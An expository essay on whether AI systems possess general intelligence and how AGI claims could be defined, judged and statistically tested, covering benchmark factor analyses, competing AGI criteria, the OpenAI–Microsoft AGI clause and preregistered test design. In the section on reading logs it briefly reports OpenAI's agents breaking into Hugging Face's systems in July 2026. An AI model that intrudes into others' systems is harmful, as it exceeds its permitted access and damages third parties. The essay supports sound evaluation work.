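Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether people have a general intelligence. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single general ability, g, to explain it. The pattern is real, but psychologists still disagree about whether one ability causes it.

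Language models' scores on different tests correlate even more strongly than people's do. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) compared the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.73 (1 is perfect), compared with the usual 0.45 to 0.50 in people. One general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in the models' scores, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

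*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a smaller study, similarly found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. But the paper treats this as a weakness of the benchmarks, because the result suggests that many of them measure much the same thing. Ilić and Gignac had a similar worry about their own tests, which didn't cover spatial ability. They avoided calling their factor "artificial general intelligence" and left open whether it reflected intelligence or just acquired knowledge.

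Correlated scores don't require a single underlying ability. If three models had read 100, 1,000 and 10,000 randomly chosen textbooks, the third would probably know the most chemistry and the most law, so scores in the two subjects would rise together even if learning chemistry didn't help with law. Krakauer points out that real models differ in much the same way. Early models are bad at everything and later ones are good at everything, they learn from overlapping collections of text, and developers try to improve their scores on the same well-known benchmarks.

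The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor could appear even without any general ability. This could happen if the mind had a huge number of small, independent elements and each test drew on a random selection of them. Scores on two tests that used fractions p and q of the elements would correlate at about √(pq). If each test used half the elements, the correlation would be 0.5, close to the average in humans. The 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found would require each test to use about 73% of the elements.

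Size could also explain much of the pattern. Kearns found that the main factor in models' scores seemed largely to reflect the models' size. When he fitted a statistical model that treated size separately, that factor disappeared, and his estimates predicted scores on new benchmarks better than an existing method did. In Ilić and Gignac's data, general ability correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters (the weights in a model). If every test had that same correlation with size, removing the effect of size would only reduce the average correlation between tests from 0.73 to about 0.62. So the number of parameters can't be the whole explanation, though that number leaves out how much text each model learned from.

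General ability in language models could be real even if it correlated perfectly with model size, because increasing a model's size might produce that ability. To test whether the ability is real or an illusion, researchers could train models of the same size on text from different fields and check whether learning one field improves performance in others.

Krakauer thinks the general factor may be breaking up as models specialize. The factor explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. He warns that four models are too few to confirm this. If four models had unrelated scores on four tests, the largest factor would still explain about 60% of the variation on average. The 64% is therefore very weak evidence either for or against a general ability.

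Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard would rather measure generality, meaning how well a model performs over a wide range of tasks, than look for intelligence. They define generality as the model's average score on tasks drawn at random from some collection, and they also want to know how performance changes as tasks get harder. This measure doesn't assume that a hidden ability explains the average. They think overlap between tasks can account for the correlations between scores, so talking about intelligence adds nothing useful.

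This is probably enough for OpenAI's charter, whose definition of AGI doesn't depend on whether a system does most jobs with one ability or a thousand. But it leaves the choice of tasks open. A model that scores 95% on desk work and 10% on physical work averages 86.5% if desk work makes up nine tenths of the collection, and 52.5% if it makes up half. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the same criticism of performance-based definitions of AGI, which don't specify the tasks, how to combine the scores or what counts as success, so the person making the claim often gets to choose.

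If models have no single general ability, testers also have to sample a wide range of tasks. If one ability accounted for most of a model's successes, a few well-chosen tests would support predictions about tasks nobody had tried. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard show that the error in estimating generality has two parts. One shrinks as testers add questions to each task, but the other shrinks only as they add more tasks.

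The general factor can't settle whether any particular model is AGI either. It describes how scores vary across a group, and a group of models that all perform terribly could still have a very strong one. If every model got full marks on every test, the scores wouldn't vary, so there would be no general factor even though the case for AGI would be at its strongest.

### Blaming the setup or the training data

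The physicist Pierre Duhem observed in 1906 that scientists never test a hypothesis by itself. A prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions, for example that the instruments work. If the prediction fails, at least one of these beliefs is wrong, but the result doesn't show which. The philosopher W. V. Quine later argued that people can keep any belief, whatever happens, if they change enough of their other beliefs.

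Anyone testing the claim that Astra learns new skills as efficiently as people do must also assume that the prompt is clear, the harness lets Astra keep what it has learned, the service is running the right version and the scoring accepts correct answers. If Astra fails, a believer can say that one of these assumptions was wrong, and if it succeeds, a sceptic can say that its training data contained something very similar to the test.

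People who blame the test setup for a model's low score may be right, and so may people who blame leaked problems for a high one. OpenAI blamed the harness for GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3, and changing two settings tripled the score on the public games. Sceptics who suspected that models had seen some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified were also right. The same thing happens in other sciences. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers blamed an unknown planet, calculated where it should be and found Neptune close by. When Mercury strayed too, some astronomers blamed another planet, which they called Vulcan, but nobody ever found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the orbit. Blaming an unknown planet was reasonable at first in both cases because astronomers knew where to look for it.

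Checking a test's assumptions beforehand makes it less convincing to blame a failure on the setup. Suppose a believer is 90% sure of the claim but only 60% sure that the setup is sound, and that Astra will pass if both are true and fail otherwise. If Astra fails, she can blame the setup and remain 78% sure of the claim. If earlier checks had made her 95% sure of the setup, the same failure should reduce her confidence in the claim to 31%.

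The reverse calculation applies to a sceptic. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that the claim is true and a 40% chance that leaked data would let Astra pass even if the claim is false. A pass should raise his confidence in the claim to only 22%. If the testers write new tasks and keep them private, so that the chance of a leak is only 5%, a pass should raise his confidence to 69%.

The two sides can therefore agree on the assumptions in writing before anyone runs the test. The believer approves the prompt, the harness, the version and the number of attempts, and the sceptic approves how the testers will write the tasks and keep them secret. Both also agree on which result would count against their side. To check the harness, the testers could first run a task that Astra can certainly do. They could also include a simple program that ought to fail, as Jones and Bergen did with ELIZA,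 because a test that such a program passes is too easy.

Altmeyer and colleagues ask for severe tests, which a false claim would probably fail. A test is not severe if a believer approves only easy tasks or a sceptic insists on tasks that most people would fail. Writing down the terms beforehand lets others see whether the test was severe.

This doesn't remove every excuse, because the two sides may overlook an assumption or agree on a bad one. ARC Prize chose its official harness before it tested Sol, and the harness still discarded the model's reasoning after every move. A believer who finds such a fault afterwards can fairly ask for another test, but she should say what score she expects once the fault is fixed. The testers should also use new tasks, because the model's developer may have learned from the old ones.

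## Proposed criteria for AGI and who would apply them

Two sides who want to agree on the terms of a test could start from published criteria. Some of these set a numerical pass mark, which makes them much more definite than anything Brockman or Huang said. But somebody still has to decide whether a system has reached the mark, and under most of the proposals two competent judges could easily disagree.

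### Google DeepMind's levels and its newer framework

In 2023, Google DeepMind proposed a scale that rates a system's performance separately from its generality. Its definition of "general", reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a general system is "Competent" if it does as well as the median skilled adult on most tasks. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" requires outperforming all humans. On this scale, the systems of about 2024 were only "Emerging AGI", one level below Competent.

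The scale has no single pass mark for AGI, so someone who accepts "Emerging AGI" as AGI can say that it arrived years ago, and someone who insists on "Expert" can disagree. The scale also treats generality as yes-or-no. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized this and proposed five levels of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters.

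*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a newer framework from the same company, describes in more detail how to do the measuring. It divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give a system and a large sample of people the same private tasks, with the same instructions and tools. An independent third party would audit the tasks and the results. For each faculty, the testers would report what percentage of the people the system outperformed.

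This framework has no pass mark either. A system below the human median in any of the ten faculties has a significant weakness, and one above the median in all of them would probably do well in many real situations. Even a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty would need further scrutiny, because no sample captures the full range of human ability.

Only about 1 person in 11 would be above the median in all ten faculties if people's scores followed a normal distribution and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, which is close to the usual figure for human mental tests.

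The choice of comparison group matters as much as the choice of tasks. The 2023 levels compare a system with skilled adults, whereas Burnell and colleagues propose comparing it with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. A model that drafts contracts better than 95% of that sample might still be worse at it than most lawyers.

Nobody could apply the whole framework when it came out in March 2026. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and were still developing new tests with academic researchers. Google DeepMind builds frontier models itself, so an independent audit would be essential.

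### A score out of 100

Under *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), a system counts as AGI if its cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by studying which human test scores rise and fall together. Each of ten broad abilities is worth 10 points, and only a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

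| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so proving the Riemann hypothesis would not have raised its score. This limit is reasonable for a test of whether a system matches an educated adult, but it means that major discoveries barely affect the score. Most of the points GPT-5 missed were for things that people find easy, such as remembering yesterday's conversation.

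The team acknowledges that equal weights are a choice. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20 points each and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40, GPT-5 would score about 74 instead of 57. But the weights don't affect whether a system counts as AGI, because that takes a score of 100, which requires full marks in every ability. The team also warns that the total can mislead. A system with 90 points but none for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores.

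The test has no fixed set of questions. It describes tasks and gives examples, and people grade the system by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may give different scores. The lack of fixed questions makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the test, but the strict pass mark makes any disagreement between graders matter a great deal. The published scores have 47 components. If a system deserved full marks on every component, but a grader had a 2% chance of withholding them on each, the system would score 100 only about 39% of the time (0.98^47).

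A grader would also have to decide whether to credit a model with abilities that depend on its harness, the software around it. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds that hide a weakness, such as using a very long context (the text a model can process at once) in place of lasting memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, although they admit that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 depended on software that summarized its history, and graders could disagree about whether to credit Astra with that memory or call it a contortion.

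### Ten tasks and a bet

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, sets out the terms of a bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expects rapid progress. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000. They agreed that eight successes would be "strong evidence" for the "general" in AGI.

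Four tasks are ones they would expect of ordinary adults:

- follow a new film and explain its plot, characters and jokes
- do much the same with a new novel
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.

Two more require expert ability: writing persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases, and reliably producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert user. The last four, which are at the limit of human ability, are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

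Only six of the tasks are within reach of ordinary adults or experts, so a system must complete at least two of the hardest four to reach eight. In September 2026, Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objected that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. That is a good reason not to treat seven successes as proof that a system isn't AGI, but it doesn't count against the bet, which covers only what eight successes would show.

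A panel of judges, chosen by mutual agreement, will have broad discretion and as many months as it needs. It can count a task as feasible even if nobody has built a product for it, as long as it would take only about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The proof task has the clearest rule. After a mathematician raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage suggested testing the system on 20 papers from different fields and requiring success on all of them. Astra's formalization of the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant evidence, but it covers only one proof.

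### The rules of a forecasting question

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, has asked when the first general AI system will be publicly announced. Forecasts need a definite outcome, so the question comes with detailed rules. The copy in *When will the first general AI system be devised* includes these conditions:

- The system passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose it.
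- It can control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions.
- It answers at least 75% of the questions correctly on every task in a standard question set, and averages at least 90%.

Another condition tests programming. Because of the robot condition, a system could do every kind of desk work better than people and still not qualify. None of the other proposals requires physical skill.

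One successful demonstration is enough for the Turing test and for the car task, so a developer could film a hundred attempts and publish the best. Requiring only one success makes sense for a question about when something first happens, but one success doesn't show that the system can do the job reliably.

### Whether two judges would agree

The table compares the proposals. The last column assumes that both judges are competent and honest.

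| Proposal | What it measures | Pass mark | Where two judges could differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's 2023 levels | Performance against skilled adults on most non-physical tasks | A percentile for each level from Competent up, but no single mark for AGI | Which tasks to include, and which level counts as AGI |
| Burnell and colleagues | Ten faculties, against a sample of adults | None | How to combine tasks into one score for each faculty |
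| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten abilities of a well-educated adult | 100 out of 100 | Marks for individual tasks, and whether workarounds count |
| Marcus and Brundage | Ten demanding tasks | Eight | Quality of writing, and how much human help is acceptable |
| Metaculus question | Conversation, robotics, knowledge and programming | Every condition | Whether the Turing test was well designed |

Judges are most likely to agree about the Metaculus knowledge test, because anyone with the answer key can count correct answers. But its questions are public, so a model may have seen them in training. Whether writing is "Pulitzer-caliber" is much harder to judge, but that test has no answer key for a model to memorize.

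Researchers could measure how much the judges agree by giving the same outputs to two panels that don't communicate, but they would have to allow for agreement by chance. If each panel passed 90% of the outputs at random, the two would agree on about 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so agreement on 85% would be only slightly better than chance.

### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, published a report on 10 September 2026. Instead of choosing one definition, it listed tests and frameworks that researchers had proposed, including the Marcus–Brundage tasks and DeepMind's levels, and looked for public evidence of how Astra did on each.

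Besides results on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath, the report lists OpenAI's figures for Astra of 72.6% on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld 2.0, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores aren't on a common scale, so averaging them wouldn't show how close Astra was to AGI.

Some of the best-known proposals had no result for Astra. For Turing's imitation game, the report lists only evidence from earlier GPT models, which is weak support for any conclusion about Astra because a more capable model isn't necessarily better at passing for a person. The report has the same entry for the Lovelace Test, which asks whether a machine can create something its designers can't account for. Judges could easily disagree about whether a model passes this test too, since developers can't fully explain most of what a language model writes.

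The report concludes that "There is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI." Researchers hadn't agreed on a test that could decide the question, and nobody had tried some of the proposed ones on Astra, so the conclusion doesn't mean that Astra failed.

The AGI Society also warns against pooling results from different systems. Suppose that three models can each do a different three of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks. A headline claiming that AI can now do nine of the ten would be true, although no single system can do more than three. Marcus and Brundage anticipated this and ruled out using ten completely separate systems, though they allow some tailoring to each task.

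A different OpenAI model found the Navier–Stokes proof, so crediting it to Astra would be this kind of pooling. A similar problem can arise with a single model. Astra's exploit-writing scores and its best ARC-AGI-3 score came from different set-ups, so together they don't describe the product customers received.

OpenAI could reasonably answer that it might combine several models in one product, with software that sends each question to the model best suited to it. That product would be a single system, so the models' abilities would count together. But someone would have to test the product as a whole, because the software might send a question to the wrong model or lose information between models.

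### The panel that would have checked OpenAI's claim

For several years, a declaration of AGI had legal consequences. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the arrangement to 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. In December 2024, The Information reported that under a 2023 agreement between the companies, OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Hendrycks and colleagues object to financial tests of this kind because the iPhone also makes billions and isn't intelligent.

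According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early. The companies changed this in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that "an independent expert panel" would verify any declaration. Several things depended on AGI under the new terms:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
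- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its Azure cloud service would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's API, until AGI.

OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had one to resist, which is a good argument for an outside panel. The announcement didn't say who would choose the experts, what definition they would use or how they would vote. In a joint statement with Microsoft in February, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition and the process for applying it were unchanged, but again didn't describe either.

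On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement in identical statements. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI could serve its products through any cloud provider.

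Accounts differ on how much of the old arrangement survived. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead, though he adds "As far as I can tell". Tech Trenches makes the narrower claim that reaching AGI no longer frees OpenAI from its payments to Microsoft, but it also quotes Brockman saying in September that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore". The joint announcement shows that AGI no longer determines the payments or Microsoft's exclusive rights, but it doesn't mention the panel, the contractual definition or the rights to research methods. Brockman's remark suggests that those provisions are gone too, and he is in a position to know, but neither company's April statement confirms it.

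Astra came out 129 days after the amendment. Under the October terms, a formal declaration that Astra was AGI would have gone to the panel. In September, according to Fried, Brockman instead left users to decide whether it was. OpenAI may treat its next big goal similarly. The Decoder reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist want a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and plan to "define what that means" at that point.

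### What a survey or panel of experts can show

When no contract requires a panel, people may look to surveys of experts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for a report it published in March 2025. About 76% thought scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

This is good evidence that many researchers doubted the industry's main strategy at the time. If the 475 respondents had been a random sample of AI researchers, the margin of error would have been about 4 percentage points, but that margin doesn't account for who received the survey and who answered it. A survey of engineers at OpenAI might have produced a very different figure.

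The 76% also doesn't show whether Astra is AGI. Respondents answered a question about a method well over a year before Astra existed, and OpenAI may have used techniques that the respondents wouldn't have counted as scaling up. Unless a survey defines AGI, two people who choose the same answer may mean different things by it.

Experts can disagree about the same system. Hours after Huang said that AGI had arrived, Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester thought Huang's claim sounded more like marketing than measurement, but still concluded that AGI had arrived. Counting the experts on each side wouldn't show whether they disagreed about Astra's abilities or about the meaning of AGI.

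A panel would be more useful if it had one definition, access to the system and time to test it. If 18 of 20 experts then agreed that Astra matched a well-educated adult on all ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, their agreement would be substantial evidence that Astra met it. The same agreement would be much weaker evidence if all 20 had only read OpenAI's launch announcement, because they would be relying on the same few numbers.

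Even a well-informed majority can be wrong. Superforecasters thought it unlikely that anyone would solve another Clay prize problem by the end of 2026, but they were predicting an event, so the Riemann proof could count against their forecast. When experts vote on whether a system is AGI, no similar event can show that they were wrong unless they have also said what the system should be able to do.

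## What evidence could confirm or reject an AGI claim

Suppose a company says its new system is AGI under the definition in OpenAI's charter, and the company and its critics agree to a test that could prove either side wrong. Researchers already use most of the necessary methods in small studies, but an AGI test would need thousands of tasks and a kind of access that developers have so far offered outsiders only for safety work.

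### Fixing the claim and the system

The company first has to turn the charter's definition into a numerical claim, such as "In each of ten kinds of desk work, our system, working alone, completes at least 95% of tasks to a professional standard, and qualified workers complete fewer." It also has to say what result would refute the claim, such as a success rate clearly below 95% in any one of the ten. Otherwise it could dismiss a bad result in bookkeeping by deciding afterward that bookkeeping doesn't matter. Both sides also need to agree beforehand that the ten kinds of work make up "most economically valuable work".

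*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting on AI tests in which designers state which claim their test is meant to support and whether they published a plan before building it. OpenAI gives similar advice about outside evaluations.

The company then freezes the whole system, including the weights, system prompt, harness, tools, filters and reasoning effort. It also empties the memory and publishes a checksum for every file. Otherwise, the version that passed might no longer exist. Freezing also protects against contamination, because a system frozen in March can't have trained on tasks written in April.

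Testers who can only send queries have weaker safeguards against a change in the model. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) specified an exact version of each model, checked the model name returned with every reply, and stopped the run if the name was wrong. This check catches an accidental switch but not a change that the provider doesn't report, because the provider supplies the name. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) specified even the graphics card and its driver. Its plan allowed one hardware change before the replication began and required the experiment to stop after any later change. For a closed system, the developer would have to keep equally detailed records and let the testers check them.

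### Registering the plan

Before the first run, the testers publish the settings, the scoring rules, the number of attempts and the allowed reasons for excluding a result. They keep the tasks secret but publish a checksum of them, so anyone can later confirm that nobody swapped them.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) fixed its system, data, scoring program and hypotheses in advance, then ran each test once. After finding a measurement flaw in earlier tests, the researchers added a dated amendment to the plan for the third test before reading any of its answers. They kept the original measures alongside the new ones. That seems the right way to repair a bad plan, because readers can compare both sets of results.

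Rules about which replies to exclude can decide a test's result. *IatroBench* (2026), which tests whether models leave out important medical information, registered a plan to exclude empty replies. In the analysis of its first hypothesis, it instead gave GPT-5.2's empty replies an omission score of 4. Under the registered rule, the hypothesis held for only five of the six models. Readers can see this because the paper lists its departures from the plan. In a test of AGI, a critic might call an empty reply a failure while the model's developer blamed the network. A simple rule would be to count empty replies as failures unless the testers' own equipment logged a fault.

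The plan also has to include a rule for combining results. Sarkar compared two equally defensible rules for merging repeated measurements and found that the choice between them changed four of the eight rows in his ranking.

Testers can even register a plan before the system exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) published its protocol on 25 March 2026 and then applied it to six models released afterwards. This prevents testers from picking the model or the prompt that gives the answer they want. Testers could commit to running an AGI test on a company's next frontier release, so that critics couldn't design the test around a system's known weaknesses. But the developer could train its model for the published plan, which is another reason to keep the tasks secret.

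### New tasks and comparable people

People outside the company should write the tasks, and the testers should use a random selection of them. If either side chose the tasks, it could favour work that the system was known to do well or badly.

Qualified workers then do the same tasks with the same instructions, time and tools, and the graders don't know who or what produced each piece of work. Giving the workers and the model the same tools takes care. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG that let it write and run code, and Astra built small programs for individual games, such as a maze solver. The human testers didn't even have a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. For desk work, giving both the workers and the model an ordinary computer would be fairer.

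The workers' results also show whether 95% is a sensible pass mark. If the workers complete 90% of 260 tasks, their true success rate is probably between 86% and 94%, and a system that exceeds 95% outperforms them. If they complete 98%, a system that completes 95% is reliable but worse than the workers it is supposed to outperform.

### Two harnesses and a complete record

The testers run the system in a common harness, to make comparison with other systems easier, and in a harness chosen by the provider, which is closer to what customers use. ARC Prize now plans to report both results for ARC-AGI-3. The testers must decide in advance which harness determines the verdict, or the provider gets two chances to pass. If the claim is about a product, the verdict should depend on the harness that the provider's customers use.

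The testers record every attempt, including those that crash, and every human intervention. If an employee gives the system a hint, that task counts as a failure, because the claim is about a system working alone. A complete record also lets critics recount the successes.

Reading the logs may be the hardest part of testing an AGI claim. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and three outside researchers investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered much worse than human researchers'. An AGI test would also produce a lot of material, so the testers could have people read a random sample of the logs in full and use software to search the rest.

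### A second team

A second team then reruns the original tasks on the preserved system to check that the result is reproducible, before trying to replicate it by testing the same system on new tasks.

Even careful researchers can get different results on new data. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) recorded 13 predictions before its final test, with numerical limits based on its development data. It then ran the test once on held-out data, and nine of the 13 predictions held exactly as specified.

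### How many tasks the test needs

Suppose the tasks are independent, so that success on one doesn't change the chance of success on the next. A system with a success rate of r then completes n tasks in a row with probability r^n. At a rate of 95%, it would complete 58 in a row about 5.1% of the time and 59 in a row about 4.9% of the time. So 59 successes without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is at least 95%.

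*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the general formula. After n successes and no failures, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result is

U = 1 − α^(1/n)

where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses the approximation 3/n, which is easier to remember. Either way, stricter standards quickly become expensive. A failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 successes in a row, and one below 1 in a billion takes about three billion.

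Requiring 59 successes in a row also fails many good systems. A system that succeeds 99% of the time has only a 0.99^59, or about 0.55, probability of passing in one domain. Its probability of passing in all of ten domains is 0.55^10, or about 0.003, so a system that easily exceeds the standard would pass about once in 375 tests.

The solution is to use more tasks and permit a few failures. Each row of this table gives 95% confidence that the success rate in a domain is at least 95%.

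| Tasks per domain | Maximum failures | Chance that a 99% system passes one domain | Chance that it passes all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% | 0.3% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% | 25% |
| 208 | 5 | 98% | 83% |
| 260 | 7 | 99.5% | 95% |

With 260 tasks in each domain, the test needs 2,600 in total. A lower confidence level would require fewer tasks. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests software agents, calculates that 184 trials with five failures are enough for 90% confidence, compared with 208 for 95%.

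The larger test is no easier for a weak system to pass. A system whose true success rate is below 95% in even one domain has less than a 5% chance of passing that domain, and it has to pass all ten. So the testers don't need a stricter limit in each domain to guard against a false pass.

### Why similar tasks weaken the result

Real tasks are rarely independent. Suppose a bookkeeping test has 59 invoices that follow only six templates, and the system always handles either every invoice on a template or none of them. The test then gives only six independent results. Even if the system succeeds on all six templates, the testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that its success rate over templates is at least 61%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* also warns against treating invoices from one supplier's template as separate trials.

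Most similar tasks are less strongly correlated than that. If the 260 tasks in a domain came in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, they would provide about as much information as 70 independent tasks. Seven failures out of 260 would then support a success rate of only about 91%. The testers can avoid this by taking one task from each of many sources. If they can't find 260 sources, they can use several tasks from each and calculate the margin of error from the differences between sources.

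Running one task 260 times measures only how reliably the system does that task, so it doesn't help test a claim about the whole domain.

### Three verdicts

The claim is *confirmed under the stated definition* if the system fails no more than seven times in any of the ten domains, outperforms the workers, and does both again for the second team on fresh tasks. A system that succeeds 99% of the time has about a 90% chance of meeting the failure limit in both rounds. Someone who prefers ARC Prize's definition can accept this verdict and still deny that the system is AGI, because the test didn't measure how efficiently the system learns.

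The claim is *rejected under the stated definition* if a valid test shows that the system's success rate in some domain is below 95%. Eight failures in 260 tasks don't show that, because a system that succeeds exactly 95% of the time would average 13. Such a system would fail 20 or more tasks only about 4% of the time in any one domain, but nearly a third of the time in at least one of ten domains. Rejecting the claim only at 24 or more failures in a domain reduces the risk of a false rejection across all ten to about 3%. The claim also fails if the workers clearly do better than the system, even if the system exceeds 95%.

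The claim is *undecided because the test was invalid* if the test itself was faulty. For example, the provider may have changed the model halfway through, or a very simple program that ought to fail may have passed. A perfect score doesn't confirm the claim if the answers leaked, and a terrible score doesn't reject it if the harness lost the system's notes. The testers should list such faults beforehand and require evidence of them, or the losing side could call any result invalid.

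A valid test can also be inconclusive. If the system fails between 8 and 23 tasks in its worst domain, the testers haven't shown whether it meets the standard. They should state in their plan how many more tasks they will run in that case. They can't continue until the system passes, because every extra look at the results gives it another chance to pass by luck.

The claim also remains undecided if the company refuses to let anyone run the test. Nobody has shown that the claim is false, but other people have little reason to accept it because the company that made it also controls the evidence.

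### What one failure refutes

A single counterexample refutes the claim that a system never makes bookkeeping mistakes, but not the claim that it is 95% reliable. Even a system that succeeds 99% of the time has about a 93% chance of failing at least once in 260 tasks. Critics who publish one ridiculous answer show that the system can fail, but not how often.

Under ARC Prize's definition, a single skill that the system can't learn would refute the claim. One failed attempt doesn't prove that the system can't learn a skill, but repeated failures are stronger evidence. If 59 independent attempts to teach it the skill all fail, we can be 95% confident that its chance of success on each attempt is below 5%. People would have to be able to learn the skill from the same instructions and amount of practice, because otherwise the system might have failed due to inadequate teaching.

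One serious failure can matter more than many minor ones. An accounts system that sends the payroll to a stranger could ruin a business, while one that formats 12 invoices badly is only a nuisance. The plan can set a separate limit for critical errors, such as fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. If the test has 2,995 tasks and permits no critical errors, a single one would stop the company from confirming its claim, but it wouldn't prove that the true rate was above the limit.

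A test result also applies only to the system tested, so neither a pass nor a failure shows how the company's next model will do.

### Keeping the system

A second team can't repeat the test if the company has deleted the system. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. This promise may cover the internal version of Claude that worked on the Riemann proof.

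This promise makes later testing possible, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to allowing it. It also covers only the weights, so a future tester might not get the old system prompt, harness or serving software.

Anthropic calls preserving a model a small and low-cost step. Keeping a model available for use is more expensive, and the company says the cost grows roughly in line with the number of models. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It kept the model available as an exception, and The Decoder reports no similar commitment for future models. An AGI test needs much less than permanent public service, since the company could store the complete system and load it for a few weeks when an approved team wants to run a test.

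Someone also has to keep the files if the company fails, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, suggests a commitment that others would take over the job. An outside custodian could also prevent a company from quietly discarding a system that had embarrassed it. But every extra copy of a frontier model's weights is another target for thieves, and a stolen copy might have no safeguards. For a recent model, it seems safer to leave the weights with the developer and let outsiders verify the checksum there. An independent custodian makes more sense once the model is too old to be especially dangerous.

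### Letting outside evaluators in

To measure how well a system performs, outside evaluators need a frozen version of it, complete logs, and a way to search the training data for their tasks. They don't need to inspect the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes access to logs and training data as "outside-the-box" and notes that developers still decide whether to give third parties access.

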